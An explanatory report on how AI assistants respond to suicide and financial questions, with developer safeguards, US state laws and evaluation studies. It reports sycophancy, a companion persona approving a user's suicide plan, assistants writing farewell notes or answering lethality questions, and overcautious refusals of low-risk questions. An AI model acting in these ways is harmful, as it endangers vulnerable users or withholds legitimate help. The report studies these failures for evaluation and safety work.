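# AI assistants and high-stakes advice on suicide and money: failures, detection and evidence of harm

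## What people ask assistants about suicide and money, and what counts as a failure

General-purpose assistants are chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that people use for any kind of task. They are neither therapists nor financial advisers, but people ask them about both suicide and money. OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Money comes up far more often. *From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT and Gemini prompts from volunteers in the United States and India, and found that half of the American users had asked about financial services at least once in three months.

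Companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, differ from general-purpose assistants because they are meant to offer an ongoing social or emotional relationship. Users often ignore this distinction. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes general-purpose chatbots as the default source of AI therapy for many people in crisis because so many people already use them.

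### Two requests

Suppose a woman tells an assistant, while asking about something else, that she is tired of being a weight on everyone. Twenty messages later, she asks it to polish a letter giving her dog to her sister for good, with notes on its food and its vet. She never mentions suicide, and taken alone, the request to polish the letter looks like ordinary editing.

Suicidal ideation, or thoughts of ending one's life, ranges from a passive wish to be dead to a plan with intent. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that a person can move in either direction along that range within one conversation. Feeling like a burden and feeling cut off from others are both recognised warning signs. Non-suicidal self-injury, in which people deliberately hurt themselves without intending to die, is distinct from suicidal ideation but is associated with a higher risk of suicide later. Past behaviour is the strongest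 predictor of suicide, and most assistants have no access to that history.

Suppose a 58-year-old man asks only where to put $60,000 he has inherited. He doesn't mention that he has credit card debt, that his workplace will close next spring, or that he has promised to help his daughter with a deposit on a flat.

Real requests about money include almost as little detail. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write the prompts they would send. The descriptions of their finances averaged 43 words, and only about a third gave a dollar amount. The investment questions averaged 27 words. One 25-year-old gave an income, a monthly rent and savings of about $80,000, then asked how to put money away now that interest rates were falling. This person did not say when they would need the money, which is the most important fact for answering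 the question.

Few people ask an assistant to move money for them. In Bilal and colleagues' American data from August to October 2025, people sought information in 63.5% of conversations about financial services and help with a judgement in 58.6% (some sought both). They asked the assistant to carry something out in only 0.3%, so nearly all the replies could lead to a transaction only if a person acted on them.

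### How replies about suicide fail

Five kinds of failure recur in the research. An assistant can miss the disclosure, supply harmful material, encourage the user, refuse to engage, or name a helpline but still help with the harmful task.

An assistant that misses the disclosure in the woman's letter corrects the commas and compliments her on its warmth. The information that would have changed the reply is elsewhere in the conversation, or in another one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) makes the same point about requests that look ordinary until someone reads them alongside earlier signs of distress. Testers at Common Sense Media, a child-safety nonprofit whose work Saltz and Leibowicz summarise, called such clues "breadcrumbs" and found that chatbots often processed each message by itself. An assistant can also acknowledge the distress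 but do nothing more. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots spotted distress well but frequently gave no crisis resources, such as helplines, emergency numbers or other human help.

Harmful material includes any information that makes a suicide attempt easier and, less obviously, a farewell note or help with practical preparations for death. Such requests are hard to judge because a novelist may want the same text as a person at risk. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, tested 77 versions of AI systems in 2026 and found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes respond poorly to creative writing and role-play about suicide.

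Open encouragement of suicide has become rarer in the leading models but still occurs in companion products. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a companion persona that met a simulated user's plan with warmth and approval and offered no crisis resource in 20 turns. This example doesn't show how common such failures are. A less obvious failure is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user says, including that things are hopeless. Good clinicians take the person's pain seriously while gently questioning their belief that they are a burden.

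An assistant also fails when it refuses to discuss suicide and only gives a helpline number, even though this looks safe. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a person in crisis may do harm. A helpline number is no substitute for a safety plan, in which a patient and clinician write down warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Some users also avoid helplines because they fear being hospitalized against their will. Blunt refusals also block harmless questions, such as a student's request for national statistics.

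The last failure on the list is a reply that mixes helpful and harmful behaviour. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* reports that Transluce found such replies increasingly common. The assistant urges the user to seek support and then writes a farewell note. Older systems tended to write the note without expressing concern, so this is some improvement, but a safety test that only checks for a helpline would pass the reply.

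*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) divides harmful replies more finely, into 15 patterns, including "empathy without discernment". No scheme removes the underlying disagreement about what a good reply is, which makes any published failure rate uncertain. OpenAI writes detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour, which it calls taxonomies, yet clinicians who rated replies for the company reached the same verdict only 71% to 77% of the time.

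### How replies about money fail

An assistant fails here if it gets a fact or rule wrong, gives advice that does not suit the person, refers them to a costly or dubious service, or agrees with a bad plan.

A wrong fact might be last year's contribution limit or a tax threshold from another country. These errors are the easiest to catch because they can be checked against a written rule. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025), which examined 504 answers to personal-finance questions from Reddit, reports the most errors in tax and insurance and the fewest in budgeting and debt. The models were small, so the pattern across topics is more informative than the error rates.

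Advice can be unsuitable even when every statement in it is true. The suitability standard requires advice to fit the client's goals, willingness to take risk and ability to bear losses. The man with the inheritance may be willing to hold shares, but his job ends in spring and he cannot afford a bad year. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that language models conflate willingness with ability, recommending portfolios that followed the client's stated appetite for risk but barely responded to age, income, time horizon or the need for ready cash.

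How safe a reply is depends on who is asking. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected replies from three leading models to general questions about money and health. An LLM judge, a language model used in place of a human rater, scored each reply for a generic user and then scored the same reply for a described person. For the most vulnerable profiles, which combined several problems such as low income, debt and isolation, the score fell from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). Adding the details that people said they would disclose to the prompt did not close the gap. Kempermann and colleagues did not formally validate the judge against human experts, and they trust the direction of the result more than its size.

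A referral is a failure when the assistant sends the user to a service that charges too much, lacks authorisation or is fraudulent. Naming a company is not in itself a failure. Choukhmane and colleagues found Vanguard investment products in 7% of the replies from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and cryptocurrency tokens in 1.9%. Whether either mention was a mistake depends on the fees, the risks and the person, and can also depend on the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between activities that need a financial regulator's authorisation and those that do not. Whether an assistant's own replies fall within that perimeter depends on the legal meaning of financial advice.

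Agreeing with a bad plan also counts as sycophancy. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives the examples of endorsing a user's decision to quit a job tomorrow with no plan and calling an expensive purchase "a great investment in yourself". Users sought personal guidance in about 6% of the Claude conversations studied, and 11% of those guidance conversations concerned money. Anthropic's automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations across all subjects.

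### What a failure leaves behind

A failure in a conversation about suicide can have grave consequences within hours. It is often visible in the text, as when an assistant writes a farewell note or praises a plan. It is harder to see when the assistant misses a disclosure, because the reply may look faultless to someone who hasn't read what the user wrote perhaps twenty messages earlier.

Most financial failures are hidden in this way. In Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*, finance professor Pawan Jain gives the example of Suzy, who is 63 and recently retired. She asks a chatbot when to claim her state pension and how to draw down her savings. The answer is calm and shows its reasoning, but it may not account for her younger husband's poor health, and the conversion it recommends may raise her health insurance premiums two years later. Economists call such advice a credence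 good, meaning that the buyer often cannot judge its quality even after using it. Some people lose money and never notice, or never connect the loss to the advice. People notice a few financial failures at once, such as a transfer to a fraudster, and surveys can easily count only these.

Jain is more worried that Suzy will never call a planner because the answer made her feel she didn't need one. Common Sense Media raised the same concern about distressed teenagers, for whom an empathetic reply can feel like help while delaying real help.

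### Detecting rare conversations

Researchers look for failures in two ways. One is to write the user's side of the conversation. A single-turn test grades one reply to one message, and a multi-turn test grades the assistant's behaviour over a whole conversation, often with a simulated user. The other is to search real conversations with a classifier, a small model that flags messages showing a given kind of risk. Developers also run classifiers on live traffic to trigger escalation, which means any step beyond the ordinary reply, such as a helpline banner, a switch to another model, human review or an alert to a third person.

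Four numbers describe how well a detector works. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of risky conversations that it flags. Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are risky. The base rate is the share of all examined conversations that are risky, and it has a large effect on precision.

McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, built a detector for conversations about mental health. Against human ratings, it had a recall of 87%, a specificity of 95% and a precision of 67%. Those figures imply that about one in ten conversations in their validation sample was about mental health. If a detector with the same recall and specificity searched 100,000 conversations for something rarer, it would wrongly flag roughly 4,500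 to 5,000 of them, and its precision would be lower.

| Base rate | Truly risky | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 8,700 | 4,500 | 66% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 870 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 87 | 4,995 | 1.7% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but at a base rate of one in a thousand, a human reviewer would have to read almost sixty flagged conversations to find one that was flagged correctly. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

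### From exposure to harm

Claims about dangerous advice often slide between four different things: exposure, a bad answer, an action and a harm.

Exposure means only that such a conversation took place, but even this is hard to count because the result depends on the definition. When McBain and colleagues applied their detector to 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, 0.21% qualified under a narrow definition (a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem) and 4.90% under a broad one, a 23-fold difference.

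A bad answer is a reply with one or more of the failures above. Tests measure bad answers directly, but a test's failure rate depends on its questions. OpenAI picks cases that its models are likely to get wrong, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic.

Action is what the user then does or stops doing, such as no longer calling a friend or a financial planner. Transcripts rarely show it. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from its data how people acted on Claude's guidance or whom they would have asked instead. Some research assumes that users act on the advice. Kempermann and colleagues define safety by what happens when a user does so, and Choukhmane and colleagues simulate people who follow the advice every year from age 22 to 89. These are reasonable ways to judge advice, but they aren't evidence that people follow it.

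Showing that a reply caused harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who said that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Most people who receive a terrible reply will therefore survive, and a death after a conversation may have had other causes. With money, luck makes the link between advice and outcome even weaker. Advice to put a whole inheritance into one company's shares is bad even if the price doubles.

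## How developers detect suicide risk and what they do next

A developer has to decide how to handle a conversation about suicide while it is still going on, before anyone can know whether a reply did harm. The large developers train the model in how to reply, run separate software that scans the conversation for signs of danger, and show helpline details. OpenAI also passes some conversations to human reviewers, who can alert a relative or friend.

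According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm. Monitoring conversations for signs of self-harm or distress came later. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for these signs.

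### One message through the layers

A woman might write that she is tired of being a weight on everyone and later ask for help with a letter giving away her dog. The model's reply to her first message depends on its training and on the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Anthropic publishes the system prompt for Claude.ai, its consumer app, including the guidance on sensitive conversations. It also trains Claude with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for replies that people prefer or that fit Anthropic's idea of Claude's character. In-house experts advise on how Claude should behave in sensitive conversations.

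Developers also use classifiers to monitor conversations. OpenAI automatically blocks replies that its classifiers identify as breaking its safety rules, with stronger protection for minors and people who have not logged in. Anthropic's classifier looks for moments when the user may need support and triggers a banner when it detects one. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that some content had got through because a classifier underestimated how serious it was. If Anthropic's classifier makes the same mistake, the user sees no banner and has only the model's reply to rely on.

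The woman's remark could easily fall below either threshold. If a classifier flags it, the developer can switch the conversation to a more careful model, show a helpline banner, ask a person to review the conversation, or alert someone the user knows. The table lists which companies have publicly described each layer. Its entries for Google, Meta and xAI rely on Saltz and Leibowicz's February 2026 comparison of company policies.

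| Layer | Developers that have described it |
|---|---|
| Training or rules for the model's own reply | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI |
| Classifier or safety filter | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta (as a tool for other developers) |
| Switch to another model | OpenAI |
| Helpline message or banner | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI (reportedly inconsistent) |
| Human review of flagged conversations about self-harm | OpenAI |
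| Alert to a parent or chosen contact | OpenAI |

### OpenAI's training, rerouting and safety summaries

OpenAI uses its taxonomies of desired and undesired replies to teach the model and to score it before and after release. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, analysing the model's answers and rating different models for safety. OpenAI also changed the written principles behind the training, so that the model should support users' relationships with other people and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk, such as the woman's message. OpenAI estimates that the October 2025 update and the safeguards around it led to a 65% drop in the rate of replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of the taxonomy.

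OpenAI changed how its model refuses by using a training method it calls "safe completions." The method trains the model to help as far as it safely can, which may mean giving a partial or general answer instead of refusing outright. For example, a novelist writing about a suicide might get help portraying the grieving family but no details about the death itself.

In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*. OpenAI said that these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently. Rerouting only helps people whose distress the system detects, so it does nothing for a distressed user whose request looks like ordinary editing.

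OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could also fail in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly name a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI said it was still researching how to carry a warning from one chat into the next.

OpenAI responded to this problem in May 2026 with what it calls safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of risk. A separate model trained for safety reasoning writes them. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. If the woman had mentioned being a burden on Monday and asked about the letter in a new chat on Wednesday, ChatGPT could use a summary to connect the two. In OpenAI's own evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy,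 and a wrong note about someone's state of mind would affect later conversations.

### Alerts to parents and to a Trusted Contact

All of these measures involve only the user and the company, but parental alerts also involve a parent. OpenAI notifies the parent when its system detects that a teenager is in acute distress, but only if the two have linked their accounts. Axios expected that it would be hard to persuade teenagers to do this. Parents do not get full transcripts, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*.

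The alerts may also fail when they are needed. In October 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media's testers had found failures in five key areas. Three days later, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that the safeguards had not produced the promised alerts.

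For adults, OpenAI introduced an optional feature called Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the process:

1. The user opts in by naming one other adult in the ChatGPT settings.
2. That person receives an invitation that explains the role and has one week to accept it. Until they do, the feature stays off.
3. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin.
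4. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a brief notification by email, text message or in the app.

In the notification, OpenAI tells the contact only that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way and asks them to check in. The notification links to expert guidance on difficult conversations but includes no chat details or transcript, so the contact doesn't learn how urgent the situation is. OpenAI concedes that a notification may not reflect exactly what the user is going through.

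Users learn of a possible alert before reviewers decide whether to send one, so they have time to call their contact themselves. They can also remove the contact in the settings at any time, but the announcement doesn't say what happens if they do so during a review. Even a review completed in an hour may be slow for someone in acute danger. ChatGPT refers users to helplines and emergency services where appropriate, whether or not a review is under way.

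The larger limitation is that the feature does nothing for people who have not set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that neither its journalist nor her editor had ever seen ChatGPT offer it. A colleague opened a new account, saw no mention of the feature, and asked the voice assistant about it, which suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone in serious distress who is typing. The company described adoption as good but gave no numbers.

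Human review also depends on having enough reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. The account is undated and may not be about the team behind Trusted Contact. Trusted Contact's one-hour figure is still a target, with no published results.

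### Anthropic's banner and written protocol

Anthropic does less after a flag, but it has described its detection in some detail. Its classifier scans active conversations on Claude.ai for users' own suicidal thoughts, fiction centred on suicide and, according to Anthropic's written protocol, requests for advice on helping someone else in distress. People who are writing such fiction or trying to help someone else may therefore also see the banner.

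The banner comes from this detection system, which is separate from Claude, so it can appear beside a reply that never mentions a helpline. It directs people to services in their own country through ThroughLine, which maintains a verified network of helplines in more than 170 countries. In the United States, it directs them to 988, the national suicide and crisis line. For users outside the United States and Britain, OpenAI also uses Find A Helpline, the directory associated with ThroughLine, so the two companies rely on much the same list.

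Users can dismiss the banner, and their accounts aren't affected whether or not they use the resources. After showing the banner, the system waits about two hours before showing it again, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. A person's state can worsen a great deal in that time, and any further prompt to seek help has to come from Claude's own replies.

Alongside the helplines, Anthropic now offers a digital safety plan made by Koko, a nonprofit that builds free mental health tools. Users can fill it out in about five minutes without an account or a clinician's help. The plan includes ways to make their surroundings safer. Anthropic advises people to fill it out when they feel steadier and to contact a helpline or emergency services if they are in crisis.

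Neither Koko nor the helplines receive anything from the conversation. This protects the user's privacy, but a person who has spent an hour explaining their situation to Claude has to explain it again to a stranger.

Some warnings reach Anthropic from outside its own detection, such as user reports of conversations or referrals from other organisations. The protocol provides internal procedures for assessing how specific and imminent the suicide risk is in these cases and for deciding on a response. It doesn't list the possible responses, and it neither mentions nor rules out alerting a relative or calling the emergency services.

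Anthropic requires users to affirm that they are 18 or over. When someone reveals a younger age in conversation, classifiers flag it for review, and Anthropic disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. One drawback is that a 16-year-old who confides in Claude about suicide and mentions school could lose access to it.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Character.AI

The other developers have published much less. Google's policy for Gemini is the most restrictive of those that Saltz and Leibowicz compare. If its system classifies a prompt as highly likely to concern self-harm or suicide, Gemini redirects the user to crisis resources and does not continue the conversation.

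Meta lets other companies build products on its Llama models and leaves much of the choice of safeguards to them. It supplies Llama Guard, a classifier with a category for suicide and self-harm, but each developer chooses whether to use it and whether to block a reply or show a banner. The same model may therefore have several safeguards in one app and none in another. Safeguards may also differ between products that use Claude, because the detection system in Anthropic's protocol covers only Anthropic's own consumer app.

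xAI classes self-harm as a "critical harm" and prohibits the use of Grok, its assistant, to promote it. Grok shares crisis resources, but reportedly not every time. Saltz and Leibowicz found no public policy on the subject from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Character.AI, whose companion chatbots families have blamed for more than one teenager's suicide, introduced parental controls in March 2025, according to Axios.

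None of these companies is known to call the police or an ambulance for a user at risk of suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz, writing in early 2026, knew of no developer that passed self-harm cases to law enforcement or connected users directly to its own human support. OpenAI may refer a case to the police when reviewers find an imminent threat to other people. In August 2025 it was not referring self-harm cases, citing users' privacy. A few weeks later its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "very reasonable" to alert the authorities about a minor whose parents could not be reached, though he described the change as not yet final, according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*.

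### What the law requires in California and New York

Both states regulate companion chatbots, but the term can be broader in law than in ordinary use. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), usually called SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as one that can give human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts customer-service bots, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026), lawyers at the firm ZwillGen, say they think this definition is likely to cover some general-purpose assistants. That would explain why a company like Anthropic has published a protocol whose wording often resembles the statute's.

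SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. Operators may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service when they express such thoughts, and operators must publish its details online. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

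From 1 July 2027 operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. The report covers the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and the protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation. Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which the statute does not define.

The referral counts will be hard to compare, because a developer whose classifier often flags crime fiction by mistake will report more referrals than one whose classifier misses half the people in danger. SB 243 limits the reports to the listed items, which do not include the number of users or how many of them contacted a helpline.

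New York's companion law took effect earlier, on 5 November 2025. Under its section on suicide, New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), an operator must make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation and must refer the user to a crisis service. This makes detection an explicit duty, while California's wording concentrates on what the chatbot produces. Unlike California's law, the New York section does not require operators to publish their protocol. A neighbouring section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *New York Statutes § 1702* (2026), requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and then at least every three hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

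Both states added rules for children in the autumn of 2026. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Adam's Law on 10 September. It replaces the parts of SB 243 that dealt with minors, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires more than a helpline notice. If an operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct way to reach 988 or a similar line, or do both. The operator must not notify the parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm, and it must tell the child when it notifies a parent.

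A developer could meet that duty with a call button alone. Once the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed on the basis of the conversations, it must also notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

Other provisions are relevant to the weakness of safeguards in long conversations. By default, a child's sessions are limited to one hour and total use to two hours a day, and the chatbot may not carry memory from one conversation to the next. The memory restriction exempts information necessary for the child's safety, so a feature like OpenAI's safety summaries could probably continue.

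Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the main protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong note that under California's proposed age rules, a user's own declaration would not be sufficient proof. If Claude counts as a companion chatbot, asking users to confirm they are adults would not be enough by itself.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed another law on 28 October. It bans 12 categories of unsafe features in companion chatbots for minors, including encouragement of self-harm (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Possible penalties are damages, destruction of data and closure of the chatbot (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

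For adults, the crisis provisions in both states require nothing beyond referral. They leave developers to decide whether to contact a relative or the emergency services, which is the most disputed decision.

### Privacy and intervention

The case for intervention begins with people who tell only a chatbot that they are suicidal. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. She later died by suicide. Axios points out that a human therapist would have had to report the danger. Clinicians accept limits on confidentiality when a patient faces imminent risk, and it is reasonable to ask why a company with the same information should do less.

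But clinicians also know their patients, work under enforceable legal limits and follow structured methods to assess risk. An assistant usually has only a few thousand words of text to go on. Calling the emergency services can also do harm. People who spoke to Saltz and Leibowicz described "active rescue", in which responders go to someone who has not asked for them, as especially fraught for minority groups that face a higher risk of police violence. People who already avoid helplines for fear of being hospitalized might also stop confiding in an assistant if they expected it to call the emergency services.

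The disagreement therefore depends partly on how many people an alert would help and how many would say less once they knew about it, and nobody seems to have either number. Privacy matters even if no alert goes out. Saltz and Leibowicz note that chatbots lack protections equivalent to those for American medical records, and that users often can't tell how long a company keeps their disclosures or whether it trains models on them.

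Trusted Contact avoids part of this conflict by asking for consent in advance. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention nonprofit, told NPR that people in her peer support groups had wanted an option like this that they could set up while thinking clearly. Those people had already spoken to others about their suicidal thoughts. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted the feature would reach people who never had. Someone who believes others would be better off without them is unlikely to name any of those people as an emergency contact. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University thought it would be ideal to offer the feature to every user before any emergency, which would at least let people decide before they were in crisis.

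The argument for telling someone is stronger with children, because parents are already responsible for them. But a parent may be the cause of the distress. Adam's Law allows for this by exempting alerts that would endanger the child, though it is hard to see how an operator would reliably know when the exemption applies.

### The cost of a false alarm

How many false alarms a developer should accept depends on what the flag triggers. Anthropic tells users that it would rather offer support unnecessarily than miss someone who could use it. This is sensible for a banner that a user can close in a second. Wrongly blocking a reply does more harm, because the user gets no answer. A mistaken alert to a friend is worse still, because OpenAI cannot take back a message suggesting that someone may be suicidal.

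OpenAI accepts some false positives so that its classifier catches enough of the real cases. Human reviewers check flagged conversations before OpenAI alerts a user's Trusted Contact, and they can catch some of the false positives. NPR estimates from OpenAI's figures that more than a million people discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT each week. A small team can review only a fraction of those conversations, so who gets a human review still depends on the classifier's threshold.

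Reviewers also can't determine the right answer from the transcript alone. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some clinicians question whether anyone should sort people into risk levels at all. A person rated low-risk may soon act on thoughts they never expressed, and someone rated high-risk may no longer be in acute distress by the time help arrives.

### Helpline messages and the choice to keep talking

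Almost every developer shows a helpline, as search engines have for more than a decade, but it is less clear how much this helps. Anthropic tells users that studies consistently find that crisis counselling reduces distress, but that evidence is about people who contact a counsellor. A banner can produce the same benefit only if the person who sees it calls or writes, and developers give no figures for this in their accounts of their banners.

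How people are referred probably matters as well. In a "warm handoff", a professional connects the patient directly to the next source of care. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which this worked significantly better than electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. A banner is closer to an electronic referral. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT, but warned that this would take time. Such a network would be closer to a warm handoff.

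Developers also disagree about whether the assistant should keep talking. Google's approach has an advantage because once Gemini stops replying, it cannot agree that things are hopeless or help with a farewell note. Stopping early also avoids the long exchanges in which safeguards tend to weaken.

OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen to have their assistants continue the conversation after detecting suicide risk. Anthropic tries to train Claude to give a supportive reply that also encourages contact with other people, and ChatGPT may offer a grounding exercise, such as naming things the user can see and touch. For someone who fears helplines, the assistant may be the only source of support they will accept at that moment. McBain and colleagues, in 2025 work that Saltz and Leibowicz quote, wrote that "hard stops", in which the model only refers the user to a hotline, could be a missed opportunity.

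One participant in the consultations for Saltz and Leibowicz's primer suggested that an assistant might act as a "gatekeeper", a more modest role than therapist. Suicide-prevention programmes train ordinary members of the public as gatekeepers, who ask directly whether someone is thinking of suicide, persuade them to accept help and refer them to it. An assistant in this role would have to ask the question, keep the person engaged if they answer reluctantly and still behave well many messages later. OpenAI has found that its own safeguards are less reliable in long conversations.

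## Tests with single questions and messages about suicide

Outsiders can't inspect a developer's classifiers or watch its reviewers, but they can send an assistant messages about suicide and grade the replies. In single-turn tests, researchers write or collect a fixed set of messages and send each one as the start of a new conversation. They usually send each message several times, sometimes 100, because a model can answer it differently each time. Clinicians, trained coders or an LLM judge then grade every reply against a written scheme.

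Several recent studies use an LLM judge because clinicians can't read tens of thousands of replies. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* compared ratings by three models from 2024 with those of expert suicidologists on 48 replies to suicidal people. The models' ratings correlated strongly with the experts' (0.81 to 0.96), but ChatGPT-4o rated 40 of the 48 replies as more appropriate than the experts did. An LLM judge with this bias can usually rank two assistants correctly, but it makes both look safer than they are.

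### The 30-question study

Later work builds on a study that Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation and colleagues published in *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025. They wrote 30 questions on topics ranging from statistics and policy to therapeutic guidance and suicide attempts. Petrova (2025) describes the procedure in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. Thirteen clinicians rated how likely a direct answer to each question was to help someone harm themselves, and the team used the average ratings to sort the questions into five risk levels. The team then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times per chatbot, which produced 9,000 replies. Two team members coded a reply as direct if it gave specific information related to the question, and as indirect if it deflected, generalised or refused.

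All three chatbots never directly answered the very high-risk questions. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk questions, but Gemini did so only a quarter of the time. It would not say, for example, which American state has the highest suicide rate.

Between those extremes, how often the chatbots answered directly had little to do with the clinicians' risk ratings. Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) reports that ChatGPT directly answered 78% of high-risk questions and 73% of low-risk ones. Claude directly answered 69% of high-risk questions and Gemini 20%. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Well Responding to Low and High Risk Suicide Questions* (2025) reports that the odds of a direct answer at the low, medium and high risk levels did not differ significantly from those at the very low level.

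The chatbots were sometimes too permissive and sometimes too cautious. ChatGPT and Claude often answered questions about how lethal particular methods are. Yet ChatGPT frequently gave no direct answer to low-risk questions about getting help, such as a request for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. When it referred people to a helpline, it gave an outdated number instead of 988. Petrova notes that the inconsistency may arise because a chatbot reacts to particular words in a question and not to the suicide-related context.

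In some studies, the model rates a person's risk instead of answering a question, and the results look similar. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of this research, describes one test in which ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini rated cases of military veterans. All three underrated the risk in the most acute cases and overrated it in the least acute. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran.

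McBain and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in late 2024. Developers have since replaced these models several times, so the percentages are out of date, but the questions are still useful.

### The same questions put to newer models

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, put the 30 questions to six newer general-purpose models and to Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. They also ran each question 100 times, but used an LLM judge to decide which answers were direct. The table gives the percentage of direct answers at each risk level.

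| Model | Very low | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 89 | 62 | 34 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 93 | 69 | 79 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 92 | 66 | 56 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36 | 55 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53 | 65 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 63 | 69 | 19 | 2 | 0 |
| Ash | 5 | 27 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

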